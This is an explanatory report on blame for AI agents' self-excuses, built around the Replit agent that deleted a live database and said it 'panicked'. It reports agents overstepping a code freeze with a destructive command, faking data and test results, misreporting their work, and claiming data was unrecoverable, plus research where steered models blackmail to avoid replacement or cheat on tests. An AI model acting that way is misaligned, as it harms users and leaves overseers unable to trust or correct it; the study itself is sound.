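# How people assign blame when an AI agent excuses its own harmful action

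## The Replit case and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Agents sometimes destroy data or do other harm during a task. When a user asks why, the agent may answer as a person would, saying that it panicked, was confused or was careless. How people assign blame after such an answer is a question of both moral psychology and law. In the best-known case, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin and afterwards told him that it had "panicked".

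Replit, based in Foster City, California, runs a website where people build and host programs. Its agent writes code from requests in ordinary English, a practice called "vibe coding". Replit billed itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software-subscription business, says he is not a programmer. Around July 10 he began building an application on a database of business contacts, and he posted about it on X almost daily. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from those posts and their screenshots. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, so the order of some events remains uncertain.

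### Invented records came first

The trouble started days before the deletion, according to the timeline of Lemkin's posts in Rebholz (2025), *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*. On July 13 the agent was adding fictitious people to the database and overwriting entries without asking. By July 16 it had admitted to filling in test results with made-up values and to being "lazy and deceptive". The next day Lemkin complained that it kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test (an automatic check that one small piece of a program works). He had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's team. According to Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he found it "full of half truths, too".

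Many reports treat these events and the deletion as one episode. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, the agent fabricated data to cover up the loss of the database. The headline of a Cybernews story, listed in the AI Incident Database as *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), gives much the same impression. But the agent invented the people on July 13, several days before the deletion, so it cannot have done so to hide the loss. The mistake matters for blame because an agent that destroys data and then forges a replacement looks much guiltier than one that pads a faulty program with invented entries and, on another day, runs a destructive command.

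Lemkin did accuse the agent of hiding the deletion itself, on separate grounds. He wrote that it had reported that its unit tests passed when they had not, and that he found the problem only when a batch job failed and he pressed for a reason.

### The deletion and the word "panicked"

Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The agent's file of standing instructions included an order, in capitals, to make no more changes without explicit permission. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capitals. Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze, so these instructions did not physically prevent changes. Replit applications at the time used one database both for trying out changes and for real data, so the agent could reach the real data whenever it worked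 on the program.

During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push` without asking first. This command normally updates a database's structure to match the program's code. Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared. Lemkin wrote on July 18, in posts embedded in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), that the data loss had happened at the end of the previous day. This probably explains why Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, puts it on day eight of the project and Athrappully on day nine.

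80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* printed the longest transcription of the agent's replies. In the earliest, the agent wrote that the database now appeared empty and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", without mentioning any act of its own. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quoted a direct question from Lemkin: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and repeated the accusation almost word for word.

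Other replies were longer. The agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and had run the command "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It added that it had thought the command safe, since Drizzle, the tool that manages the database's structure, had reported no changes. Lemkin had it rate the damage on a scale of 100, and it gave 95. When he went on asking why, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". (Why a language model produces that word, and how far a leading question helps it along, is a technical matter with its own evidence.)

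This explanation is odd because, if the database already looked empty before the command ran, the command may not have emptied it. Perhaps an earlier action had, or the agent's queries came back empty for some unrelated reason while the records were still there, or the story is wrong. The published fragments are not enough to tell which. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and that challenging it would have shown it was wrong, though he may have meant only its claim that the data had gone for good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, but the only evidence that it panicked is its own account.

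### The false claim that nothing could be recovered

Lemkin asked about getting the data back. The agent told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not work for databases and that all versions of his database were gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and on July 18 he posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Accounts of the recovery differ. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) credits Replit with restoring the database from a backup, while Fortune and Gil both report that Lemkin retrieved it himself. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project* wrongly describes the work as irrevocably lost.

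The false claim could have harmed Lemkin more than the deletion did. Vanlightly wrote in *Remediation* that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice, and that a more trusting user would have given up on records that were a few clicks away. Replit called the claim a "hallucination", the usual term for false output that a model presents as fact, and Masad explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. The Stack was more critical of Lemkin, because he could have checked Replit's own introductory guide, which stated that a rollback also reverses database changes.

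Not everyone agreed that the episode was a disaster. The Stack thought "production" was a grand word for what it considered a quickly built pet project. Fast Company wrote that this was "not a catastrophic software failure", in a passage that the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces.

### What Lemkin and Replit said afterwards

Lemkin's view of the agent's intent is hard to determine, and it changed. He wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it", but elsewhere he put "lie" in quotation marks and asked why the agent had done so. In a video he said it had "finally admitted it lied on purpose", treating the agent's own statement as evidence of its intent. On July 22 he posted that agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design".

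Lemkin gave his fullest explanation on the podcast *20VC*, which SaaStr summarized. By then he attributed the behavior to Claude, the Anthropic model that Replit's agent ran on, rather than to the agent itself. He said Claude aims above all to solve the problem and satisfy the person asking, so it tries on the first request, starts to cheat on the second, and makes things up by the third. This is closer to a theory about how the model behaves under repeated requests than to an accusation of malice, and Lemkin corrected himself to make it less of an accusation, saying that Claude "speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up". He also said that an agent will "lie about why it did it". If he is right, the agent's explanation that it panicked may also be a lie.

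He was harsher toward the company at first. He wrote that he would never trust Replit again, and asked whether it was acceptable to have no guardrails against deleting a live database. He also asked, "Our fault?", because he and his colleagues had never realized that testing and live use shared a single database. Within days he called Replit's changes "mega improvements" and went back to the product, explaining that he felt no loyalty to the company but knew the tool. SaaStr's *Vibe coding* reports that he has since built more than ten applications this way.

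Masad responded on July 20. "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database," he wrote, calling this "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and said that the company would conduct a postmortem, an inquiry into exactly what had happened. The posts that the press quoted contain nothing about panic. They are about what the agent could reach and what it could look up:

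- Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* reported the release of a trial version within days, and wondered how the company had failed to see the problem coming.
- It made the agent search Replit's documentation, so that it would stop giving false answers about recovery, and improved the rollback system.
- It promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without touching the code. Replit later released this as Plan Mode, in an announcement that the aggregator PulseAugur carries. SaaStr doubted that such a mode would truly enforce a freeze.

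According to Replit's documentation page *Database upgrade*, the agent can no longer modify a live database directly. It can still do so indirectly, because if it adds or deletes tables in the development database, those changes carry over to the live one when the user publishes.

### Who the parties are

Four roles recur in cases like this one. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the company or person that puts an agent to work and gives it access to real systems. The user gives the agent its task, and the victim suffers the harm.

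The same party can hold more than one of these roles. Anthropic was the developer of the model, and Replit was the developer of the agent. Replit was also the deployer, because it hosted the application and its database and had set up the agent so that it could write to live data. Lemkin was both the user and the victim. He was arguably also a deployer, because he chose to let an agent work on records he cared about, although he did not know how the databases were set up. How much blame people think he deserves depends partly on which role they have in mind. Someone who sees him as a deployer will be readier to criticize him, for instance by asking whether he kept backups, than someone who sees him as a victim.

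The agent ran the command and supplied the explanation, but unlike the other parties, it has no money to pay for a loss and no reputation apart from Replit's. People disagree about whether it can be at fault at all.

### Accounts, excuses and confessions

An *account* is a statement offered to explain conduct that other people find wrong. Excuses, justifications, denials and apologies are all accounts, and Replit's agent gave several kinds in a short time. Early on, it said that something had cleared the data but did not specify what, which comes close to a denial.

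Someone who gives an *excuse* admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it. "I panicked" is an excuse, and so is the agent's remark that it had thought the command was safe. In this report, a *self-excuse* is an agent's excuse for its own action. An excuse can be good or bad; even for a human, panic excuses a wrong act only under certain conditions.

A *justification*, by contrast, accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong in the circumstances. The agent did not offer one. It could have argued that the data had already vanished and that an immediate repair was worth breaking the freeze for, but instead it wrote that it had violated Lemkin's instructions and his trust.

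That last statement is a *confession*, meaning an agent's statement that it did the act and that the act was wrong. A confession may also contain an excuse, as this one did. That makes it awkward to interpret, because the agent admits wrongdoing while also giving a reason to blame it less.

*Blame* is a moral judgment against someone for a wrong. *Liability* is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. The two often occur separately, since people can blame an agent that cannot pay compensation, and a company can be liable for a harm even if nobody there behaved badly. Masad's offer of a refund establishes neither, because firms routinely repay unhappy customers without a court finding against them.

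Within about two weeks, Lemkin found fault with the agent, the company that made it, the underlying model and, tentatively, himself. His case can't show whether the word "panicked" affected how he divided the blame, because we don't know how he would have reacted if the agent had only listed the commands it had run. Does an agent's statement that it panicked change whom people hold accountable for the harm, and should it?

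## How an AI agent comes to say that it panicked

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human writing, including fiction, news and forum posts. Moods matter for this prediction because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. Nobody can specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so where guidance is missing, the model draws on what it has learned about people.

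### From the accusation to the excuse

When a user discovers missing data and demands to know why, the agent's software sends the model one long text containing the standing instructions, the user's requests, the commands the agent ran, the computer's output, the agent's earlier messages and, finally, the angry question. The model generates its reply as a likely continuation of this text and has no separate memory of the deletion. If the session is too long to fit, the software drops or condenses the older parts, and the model then explains events without the full record of them.

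People who have been caught wrecking something at work tend to write that they are sorry, that it was inexcusable, and that they panicked or weren't thinking. An AI agent trained on human writing is therefore likely to say it "panicked" when it explains a harmful action, whether or not anything like panic occurred.

Post-training also encourages this kind of answer. Developers reward the replies that human raters prefer, and models trained this way tend toward sycophancy, meaning that they agree with users too readily. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, so simply agreeing would be most of a confession. When he went on to ask why, the agent needed to give a reason to answer him.

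Nobody has shown that this happened inside Replit's agent. But such models produce every reply this way, and this explains the excuse without assuming that the agent panicked.

Some of what the agent wrote could come straight from the session's log. The log can show whether the agent ran `npm run db:push`, whether a query had come back empty beforehand, and whether the instructions forbade changes. The model can copy those facts, though it may copy them wrongly. But the log records only the order of events, with no entry for panic or for why the agent acted, so the model adds the motive itself.

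An investigator can explain much of an agent's failure without attributing a motive to it. *From Features to Actions* (2026) explains agents' failures by scoring the recorded run against a list of possible faults. On a simulated airline help desk, the strongest sign of failure was that the agent lost track of the current state. On a set of web tasks, failures more often involved a single wrong choice of tool, from which the agent seldom recovered. An explanation of this kind would be "The agent misread an empty result and chose a destructive command," which anyone with the log could check.

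### Grok's apology and its refusal to apologize

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs to undress women and children on request. Grok posts its images publicly on X, which makes it more like an agent than a chatbot that only answers questions. On December 28 it posted a sexualized image of two girls whose ages it later estimated at 12 to 16.

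A user then told Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026). Grok wrote a letter addressed "Dear Community". It expressed deep regret, called the image "a failure in safeguards" that might have broken US law, and said "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

Someone else asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote to the same community, "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal." It called the image "just pixels", told anyone who couldn't handle innovation to log off, and signed the letter "Unapologetically, Grok". Several users had the apology redone in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the *Star Wars* character.

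Futurism reported that Grok also told a user who had been flagging the images for days, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The "we" made this reply read like a company statement, and it caused as much confusion as the apology.

Many newsrooms reported Grok's statement as an apology. The journalist Parker Molloy collected their headlines in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Newsweek ran "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", and Reuters began its headline with "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images", though it later changed the headline. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW, described Grok as "searching for solutions". Gizmodo was more careful and told readers that a user had prompted the apology and that xAI had not issued it.

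The company's press office answered reporters with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies." The Daily Beast also wrote to xAI's safety team, whose automatic reply referred it to the child safety team, which did not immediately respond. Fortune (2026) reported a post from X's Safety account about the action X takes, so Lorenz (2026) slightly overstated the company's silence in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* by writing that nobody there had issued a statement. Lorenz also quoted the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters with nothing but Grok's reply to print. Molloy had no such sympathy, and thought that the automatic message was the story and that the headlines let the people who built Grok escape blame.

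Little public evidence supported Grok's claim about urgent repairs. On January 6, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had posted publicly in under five minutes. X did not restrict image-making until January 8, when it limited the feature to paying users. By then Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, according to The New York Times (2026). Someone at xAI may have been working on a fix when Grok made the claim, but nothing public suggests that Grok had any information about it.

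The same system wrote both letters about the same image, but with opposite attitudes. This clearly shows that an account can reflect what was requested rather than what happened. The letters are less relevant to Lemkin's case, because he asked a question and did not request a panicked excuse. Techdirt's conclusion that a language model cannot confess to anything goes further than the case supports, because text written to order can still be accurate. Grok had in fact made the image, as its apology stated, though readers had no reason to believe its regret.

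### Tests of stated reasons

Researchers test whether a model's stated reason is the real one by adding a hint toward some answer to a question. They keep the cases in which the hint swayed the model and check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, acknowledged the hint 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model.

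The gap probably comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and perhaps an updated version of the model, so neither figure is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1. Even by the more favorable figure, about a quarter of the answers swayed by a hint included no mention of it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) is more encouraging. It found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models that answer directly, across different kinds of cue and after a correction for false positives. This gives some reason to trust any working notes an agent wrote before it ran the command. The same reason doesn't apply to an excuse, which the model writes afterward for a user who is already angry.

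*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examines how models explain their choices after the fact. Lee gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The set was misleading because the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed who had written each answer and asked the model what had led to its choices.

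One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, and it probably did stereotype. But it was also the least accurate of the six models when it saw the answers without any context, at 23% where guessing would give 33%, and the most confident, at 88%. A thoughtful confession is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent will do better next time. The study is small, though, with three texts and a keyword count.

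The framing of the question also affects the answer. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave three language models 20 cases in which a separate agent had acted wrongly and asked them to explain the action. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified it in 16 cases and Gemini in 19, for example by presenting the error as caution about costs. This prompt invited a sensible rationale, whereas Lemkin's accusations produced a confession. The comparison is limited because the three models are now old and were explaining another system's behavior.

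### Whether a model can report its own state

An agent's report that it panicked would count as introspection only if the agent had an internal state of panic and that state helped cause the report. *Don't Ask* (2026) credits this definition to Comsa and Shanahan, who distinguish introspection from merely producing language that sounds introspective.

Some introspection seems possible for a model. When it processes the same session again, it recomputes much the same internal activity as before, so a trace of its earlier state could still be available to it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic has found that frontier models sometimes detect a concept that researchers inject into their internal activity. Plunkett and colleagues have found that models with extra training can report how heavily they weigh different factors in a decision.

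*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the test closest to the Replit question. Earlier researchers had found a "pain direction", a pattern of activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other negative feelings. Ferrara added this pattern to three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, while they did neutral tasks. In a new turn, he asked each model whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. For comparison, he also showed each model only its own altered text, without adding the pattern.

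The models almost never named the pain. The two smaller ones, with seven and eight billion parameters, never named it in 35 of 36 combinations of model setup, question wording and dose. In the remaining combination, the model named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 when it had only its text to rely on. The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named it in 2,880 trials. Even when the state was kept on during the question, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the dose the earlier researchers used.

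Yet a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and the pain state changed what the models did. With the pain direction added, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 16% to 29% when sadness was added instead. So a model can be in a state that makes it destroy a user's files and still report nothing unusual when asked.

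The models did a little better at reporting fear, the closest of these states to panic. In 6 of 20 comparisons involving fear or sadness, they named the injected emotion more often when describing themselves than when describing a neutral passage by someone else, by 2 to 30 percentage points. These states were induced artificially, and the models Ferrara tested are small and well behind the frontier, so larger ones may report more.

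According to *Don't Ask*, asking a model to rate its state also displaces the state the researcher wants to measure. If this holds for agents, questioning like Lemkin's could alter whatever was there to report.

### Training a model to own up

Developers can try to make self-reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment on a version of the GPT-5 Thinking model. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate report. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. The model can therefore earn reward for admitting that it broke a rule, without reducing the reward for its answer.

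Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed must be higher. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion rather than deceit, for instance when instructions were ambiguous. In another experiment, it deliberately used a grader that the model could fool. The model learned to cheat on its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the cheating was the easiest way to score well.

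OpenAI calls this a proof of concept, and it uses "confession" more broadly than this report does, since its model files one even when it has done nothing wrong. The larger limitation here is that the training covers only reports of compliance, which a grader can often check against the instructions and the answer. A model trained this way might become quite reliable at writing "I broke the freeze", but the method gives the grader no comparable way to check "I panicked".

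### A state that works like panic

The best evidence for taking the excuse seriously comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released a few months after the Replit incident, write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they recorded the model's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that represents that emotion concept.

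"Panicked" is one of the 171. Its vector became active when the interface froze or the data looked wrong while the model was working on a task. In one example, a search for a user account came back empty and the model wrote "Oh no!" This closely resembles the situation of an agent that runs a query and finds an apparently empty database.

The vectors also affect behavior. The researchers "steered" the model by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting it. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. It did so in 72% of runs when the "desperate" vector was added and in none when the "calm" vector was added. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the "desperate"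 vector was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly boosted.

An internal state that works somewhat like an emotion can cause a harmful act, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss "I panicked" as impossible. But the published steering results are mainly about the effects of desperation and calm on blackmail and cheating. The study did not test whether steering a model toward "panicked" makes it more likely to delete a database.

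The same work also gives reason to distrust an agent's claim that it panicked. When the researchers boosted the model's "desperate" state on a programming task, the model cheated more, but its text showed no clear sign of emotion. The words didn't match the state in Ferrara's experiment either.

The vectors also track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they respond equally to the emotions of the assistant, a user or a fictional character. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant, though they acknowledge that their methods could have missed one. Finding the "panicked" vector active while the agent writes "I panicked" would therefore prove very little about the excuse, since any sentence about panic should activate it. The relevant measurement is the vector's activity just before the agent ran the command.

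Other researchers have partly replicated the findings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) recovered emotion vectors in two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with a similar ordering from unpleasant to pleasant. This is stronger evidence that other models have these vectors than that the vectors influence their behavior.

The sharper dispute is over whose emotion it is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model can represent fear without being afraid, as it can when a character in a story is afraid. On this view, steering does not show that the emotion is the model's own, because amplifying any concept a model uses to predict text will change the text. Evidence for that would have to show that the representation changes with the model's own history and circumstances, and not just with the emotional patterns of human writing.

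Sofroniew and colleagues agree that their results do not show feeling, and they note that a model lacks the bodily side of human emotion. But they argue that the assistant acts through this character-modeling machinery, so the machinery still affects what the assistant does even if we call it role-play. That seems right on the narrow question of what caused a deletion, because if boosting a state makes the command more likely, the state is a cause, whatever its proper name.

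### What would confirm the claim in a given case

Suppose an agent has deleted a database and written that it panicked. Someone with the full session record and access to the model's internals could test this, using methods that already exist:

1. Check the story against the log. If no query came back empty before the command, the agent can't have panicked at an empty result.
2. Run the same version of the model on the record up to the moment before the command, and measure the "panicked" vector there. Compare it with copies of the session in which the query returned normal data.
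3. Suppress the vector and let the agent continue, many times over. If it runs the destructive command much less often, and suppressing random patterns of the same strength makes no such difference, the state was probably contributing.
4. Test the report separately. Give the record to a different model and ask why the agent acted. If it also answers "panic", the agent's explanation may rest on nothing but the text.

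The third test measures a rate, which leaves some doubt about any single run. In the blackmail scenario, 72 of every 100 runs with added desperation ended in blackmail, and at most 22 of those would have ended that way without it. Desperation therefore changed the outcome in at least 50 runs, but there is no way to tell which ones. The fourth test can also mislead in one direction, since a state may be real and still be obvious from the text.

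For the Replit deletion, these tests would need the session's full record and the internals of the Claude model that the agent ran on, so Lemkin could not have run most of them. He could have run a simpler test by copying the session, removing the accusations and asking neutrally what happened, then repeating this a dozen times. If the agent had blamed panic in some copies, carelessness in others and a misreading of the documentation in the rest, Lemkin would have had reason to give its first answer little weight.

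## When panic or confusion excuses, and whether it can excuse a machine

Tests like these could show that an agent was in a state resembling panic when it deleted a database, but not that the state excuses the deletion, since people often panic and still deserve blame for what they do next. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2018) distinguishes judging that an act was wrong from judging that the person who did it is to blame. Someone who offers an excuse disputes only the blame, so whether the excuse succeeds depends on facts about that person.

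### What an excuse does

The contrast between excuses and justifications goes back to "A Plea for Excuses", a lecture that the philosopher J. L. Austin gave in 1956. Austin was also interested in how finely ordinary speech separates one excuse from another. A man who means to shoot his own donkey shoots his neighbor's by mistake if he confuses the two, and by accident if he aims at his own and the neighbor's wanders into the line of fire. Replit's agent was pleading a mistake when it wrote that it had thought the command was safe. Austin also thought that few excuses clear anyone completely, and that an excuse acceptable for a small harm may be unacceptable for a serious one. For example, a man who treads on a snail can say he didn't notice it, but that wouldn't be an acceptable excuse for treading on a baby.

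In *Accounts*, the sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968) sorted excuses into four types, in which people plead an accident, a lack of knowledge or free will, a bodily drive, or somebody else's behavior. Someone who says "I was confused" is pleading a lack of knowledge, and someone who says "I panicked" is mostly pleading a lack of free will. Scott and Lyman studied which excuses people accept, not which ones they should accept. One of their examples, "I'm having family problems," is about as versatile as an agent's "I panicked." People can use it to explain drinking, depression or staying single. Everybody knows that family problems can lead to such things, so the questioner can hardly claim not to understand, and the questions stop even if the problems don't exist.

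Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* draws the distinction that matters most for machines, between excusing an action and exempting whoever did it. If someone treads on your hand and you learn that he didn't see it or was pushed, you stop resenting the injury but still treat him as a responsible person. If you learn that he is only a small child, you stop seeing him as someone to resent at all. The child has an *exemption*, a reason to treat someone or something as not answerable. Toward an exempt person we take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, train or cure him. We can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but we can at most "pretend to quarrel".

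Panic is hard to classify as either an excuse or an exemption. Strawson put "He has been under very great strain recently" with the exemptions, in a minor subgroup he passed over quickly, because it suggests that the man "wasn't himself". But a person who panics once, for an understandable reason, seems to want an ordinary excuse. He expects others to treat him as the same responsible person the next morning.

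Austin said that an excuse denies full responsibility, while the later legal philosophers Duff and Gardner say that it admits responsibility. They disagree mostly about what "responsibility" means. In *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, Duff says that being responsible for something means having to answer for it. If I break your vase, I owe you an answer, even if I wasn't at fault. "I couldn't have known it was there" is a good answer, and it stops you from blaming me. Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, adds that only someone who acts for reasons can make an excuse. A sleepwalker doesn't act for reasons and so doesn't need one. Gardner thinks that self-respecting people would much rather have an excuse than an exemption, because an exemption concedes that ordinary standards don't apply to them.

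The usual explanation of why a good excuse should stop blame comes from H. L. A. Hart, who taught law at Oxford. His *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* pointed out that advanced legal systems spare people who were unconscious or mistaken about what their movements would do. He later explained this pattern in terms of fairness, arguing that people should be punished only if they had the normal capacity to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use it. The philosopher David Brink has built a theory of responsibility on fair opportunity. It requires that the person could recognize and act on the relevant reasons, and that the situation left room to do so. *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* (Husak, 2025) argues that Brink's theory cannot explain why it matters whether someone knew that the act was wrong.

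### When panic excuses a person

No single author lists the conditions for panic, but between them these writers supply five:

1. The panic existed. Someone who was calm has no excuse, however plausible the story.
2. It caused the act. A cashier who panics during a robbery can't use that to explain money she took an hour earlier.
3. It reduced her control or her knowledge, so far that she no longer had a fair opportunity to do the right thing. Being frightened isn't enough.
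4. She was not at fault for being in that state. A pilot who skipped the emergency training has a poor claim to have been overwhelmed by an emergency.
5. She is otherwise answerable. If not, what she has is an exemption.

People disagree most about fault. Gardner imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint in a troubled frontier zone who has heard that terrorists may attack it that day. When a motorist reaches for her documents, he thinks she is going for a gun, panics, and kills her with one shot. Gardner would judge his excuse by how level-headed a soldier of that rank and training ought to be. He rejects the view that the soldier is excused if he was as level-headed as he was capable of being, because it comes too close to letting him say "I've always been a bit of a panicker". If incapacity excused people, the people most prone to panic would have the strongest excuses. For Gardner, a soldier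 who tends to panic "is unfit to be a soldier", and panicking at the checkpoint is evidence that he is unfit.

This seems right for people who take on a demanding job and keep it. It is harsher on a conscript who never chose to be a soldier and could never have become a calm one. Gardner accepts the harshness, saying there is no further question of whether a person's unfitness reflects badly on him. Readers who find that too harsh will want to consider the responsibility of whoever put the conscript at the checkpoint.

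### When confusion excuses a person

"I was confused" works similarly as an excuse, but with a false belief in place of a feeling. The person must really have held the belief and acted on it. The act must also be one that would have been acceptable, or at least much less bad, if the belief had been true. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because she thinks it is the prescribed one meets that condition. If a nurse misreads the label and gives the wrong dose of a drug she knows the patient has refused, she has an excuse only for the dose.

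The nurse's excuse also depends on how she came to be wrong. Duff's vase-breaker is blameless only if his ignorance was innocent, meaning that he did not realize the vase was there and nobody could reasonably have expected him to. The nurse's ignorance is innocent if she read both labels but mixed up the vials because the pharmacy had swapped the labels. If she never looked, her ignorance is careless and gives her a weak excuse or none.

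Careless people are a problem for any theory of blame because they don't think of the danger when they act. Hart answered that they could have thought of it. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) opens with a passage in which Hart defends holding people responsible for failing to stop and consider the dangers. Greenberg objects in *But What Does that Say About Me?* that an unused capacity to consider danger does not explain why carelessness reflects badly on someone. He wants to add the quality of the person's will, roughly how much she cared about the people she might hurt. A nurse who cares about her patients usually uses that capacity, for example by checking the label, but whether an AI agent uses it may be completely unrelated to whether the agent cares about anyone.

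### The agent that deleted the database

Suppose for now that Replit's agent is answerable for its actions. Its excuse needs evidence that it was in a state like panic and that this state led to the command, and nobody has established either. Even if both were true, the agent would have trouble showing that it lost control.

Unlike the soldier, who had a second or two to act, the agent had time to ask Lemkin what to do about a database that looked empty. It also didn't have to remember the order to change nothing without permission, because the order was written in its instructions. The agent might still have lost control in a subtler way, if its state made it ignore an order it would otherwise have obeyed. That is a claim about how the agent responds to reasons, so an association between the state and the command wouldn't be enough to establish it. An investigator could test it by repeating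 the order just before the command and seeing whether the agent in that state still ignored it.

Whether the agent was at fault for panicking depends on which view of fault one takes. If only its own earlier choices count, it was not at fault, because Anthropic and Replit decided how to train it and what job to give it. Under Gardner's standard it was at fault, because empty query results are ordinary in database work and anyone who does that work should be able to handle them calmly. An agent that can't is unfit for the job, like the conscript, no matter who is to blame for putting it there.

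Confusion is a more plausible excuse than panic because an investigator can check more of it. If the log shows that the database tool had reported no changes, as the agent said, then the agent had some reason to think the command was harmless. But even a harmless command would have broken the freeze, so this mistake could at best excuse the loss of data, not the disobedience. The agent also can't plead the kind of ignorance that interests Husak, since Lemkin had forbidden changes.

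The mistake doesn't look innocent, either. The agent could have copied the database or asked a question in moments, and the database had unexpectedly gone blank, which was a reason to distrust what the tools reported. The false claim that nobody could recover the data is a mixed case. Masad's explanation, that the agent lacked the right documentation, makes its ignorance fairly innocent, but it could have said it didn't know instead of telling Lemkin that his data was gone.

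An excuse for a machine can be defined without reference to feelings. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, imagine an accuser who names another strategy that would have prevented the bad outcome, given what everyone else did. For the accusation to be fully effective, this strategy must "weakly dominate" the one the agent chose, meaning it would have turned out at least as well whatever the others did. If it would sometimes have turned out worse, the agent had some reason for its choice, which serves as its excuse.

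Suppose an agent has two goals, to change nothing without permission and to get the program working tonight. It can run a command at once or ask first. Parker and colleagues compare outcomes by subtracting the goals missed from the goals met, starting with the most important group:

- If permission ranks higher, asking is always better, because it never breaks the rule.
- If the goals rank equally, running the command scores 0 at best (the program works, but the agent broke the rule). Asking scores 0 at worst (the agent kept the rule, but the program isn't finished). Asking still dominates.
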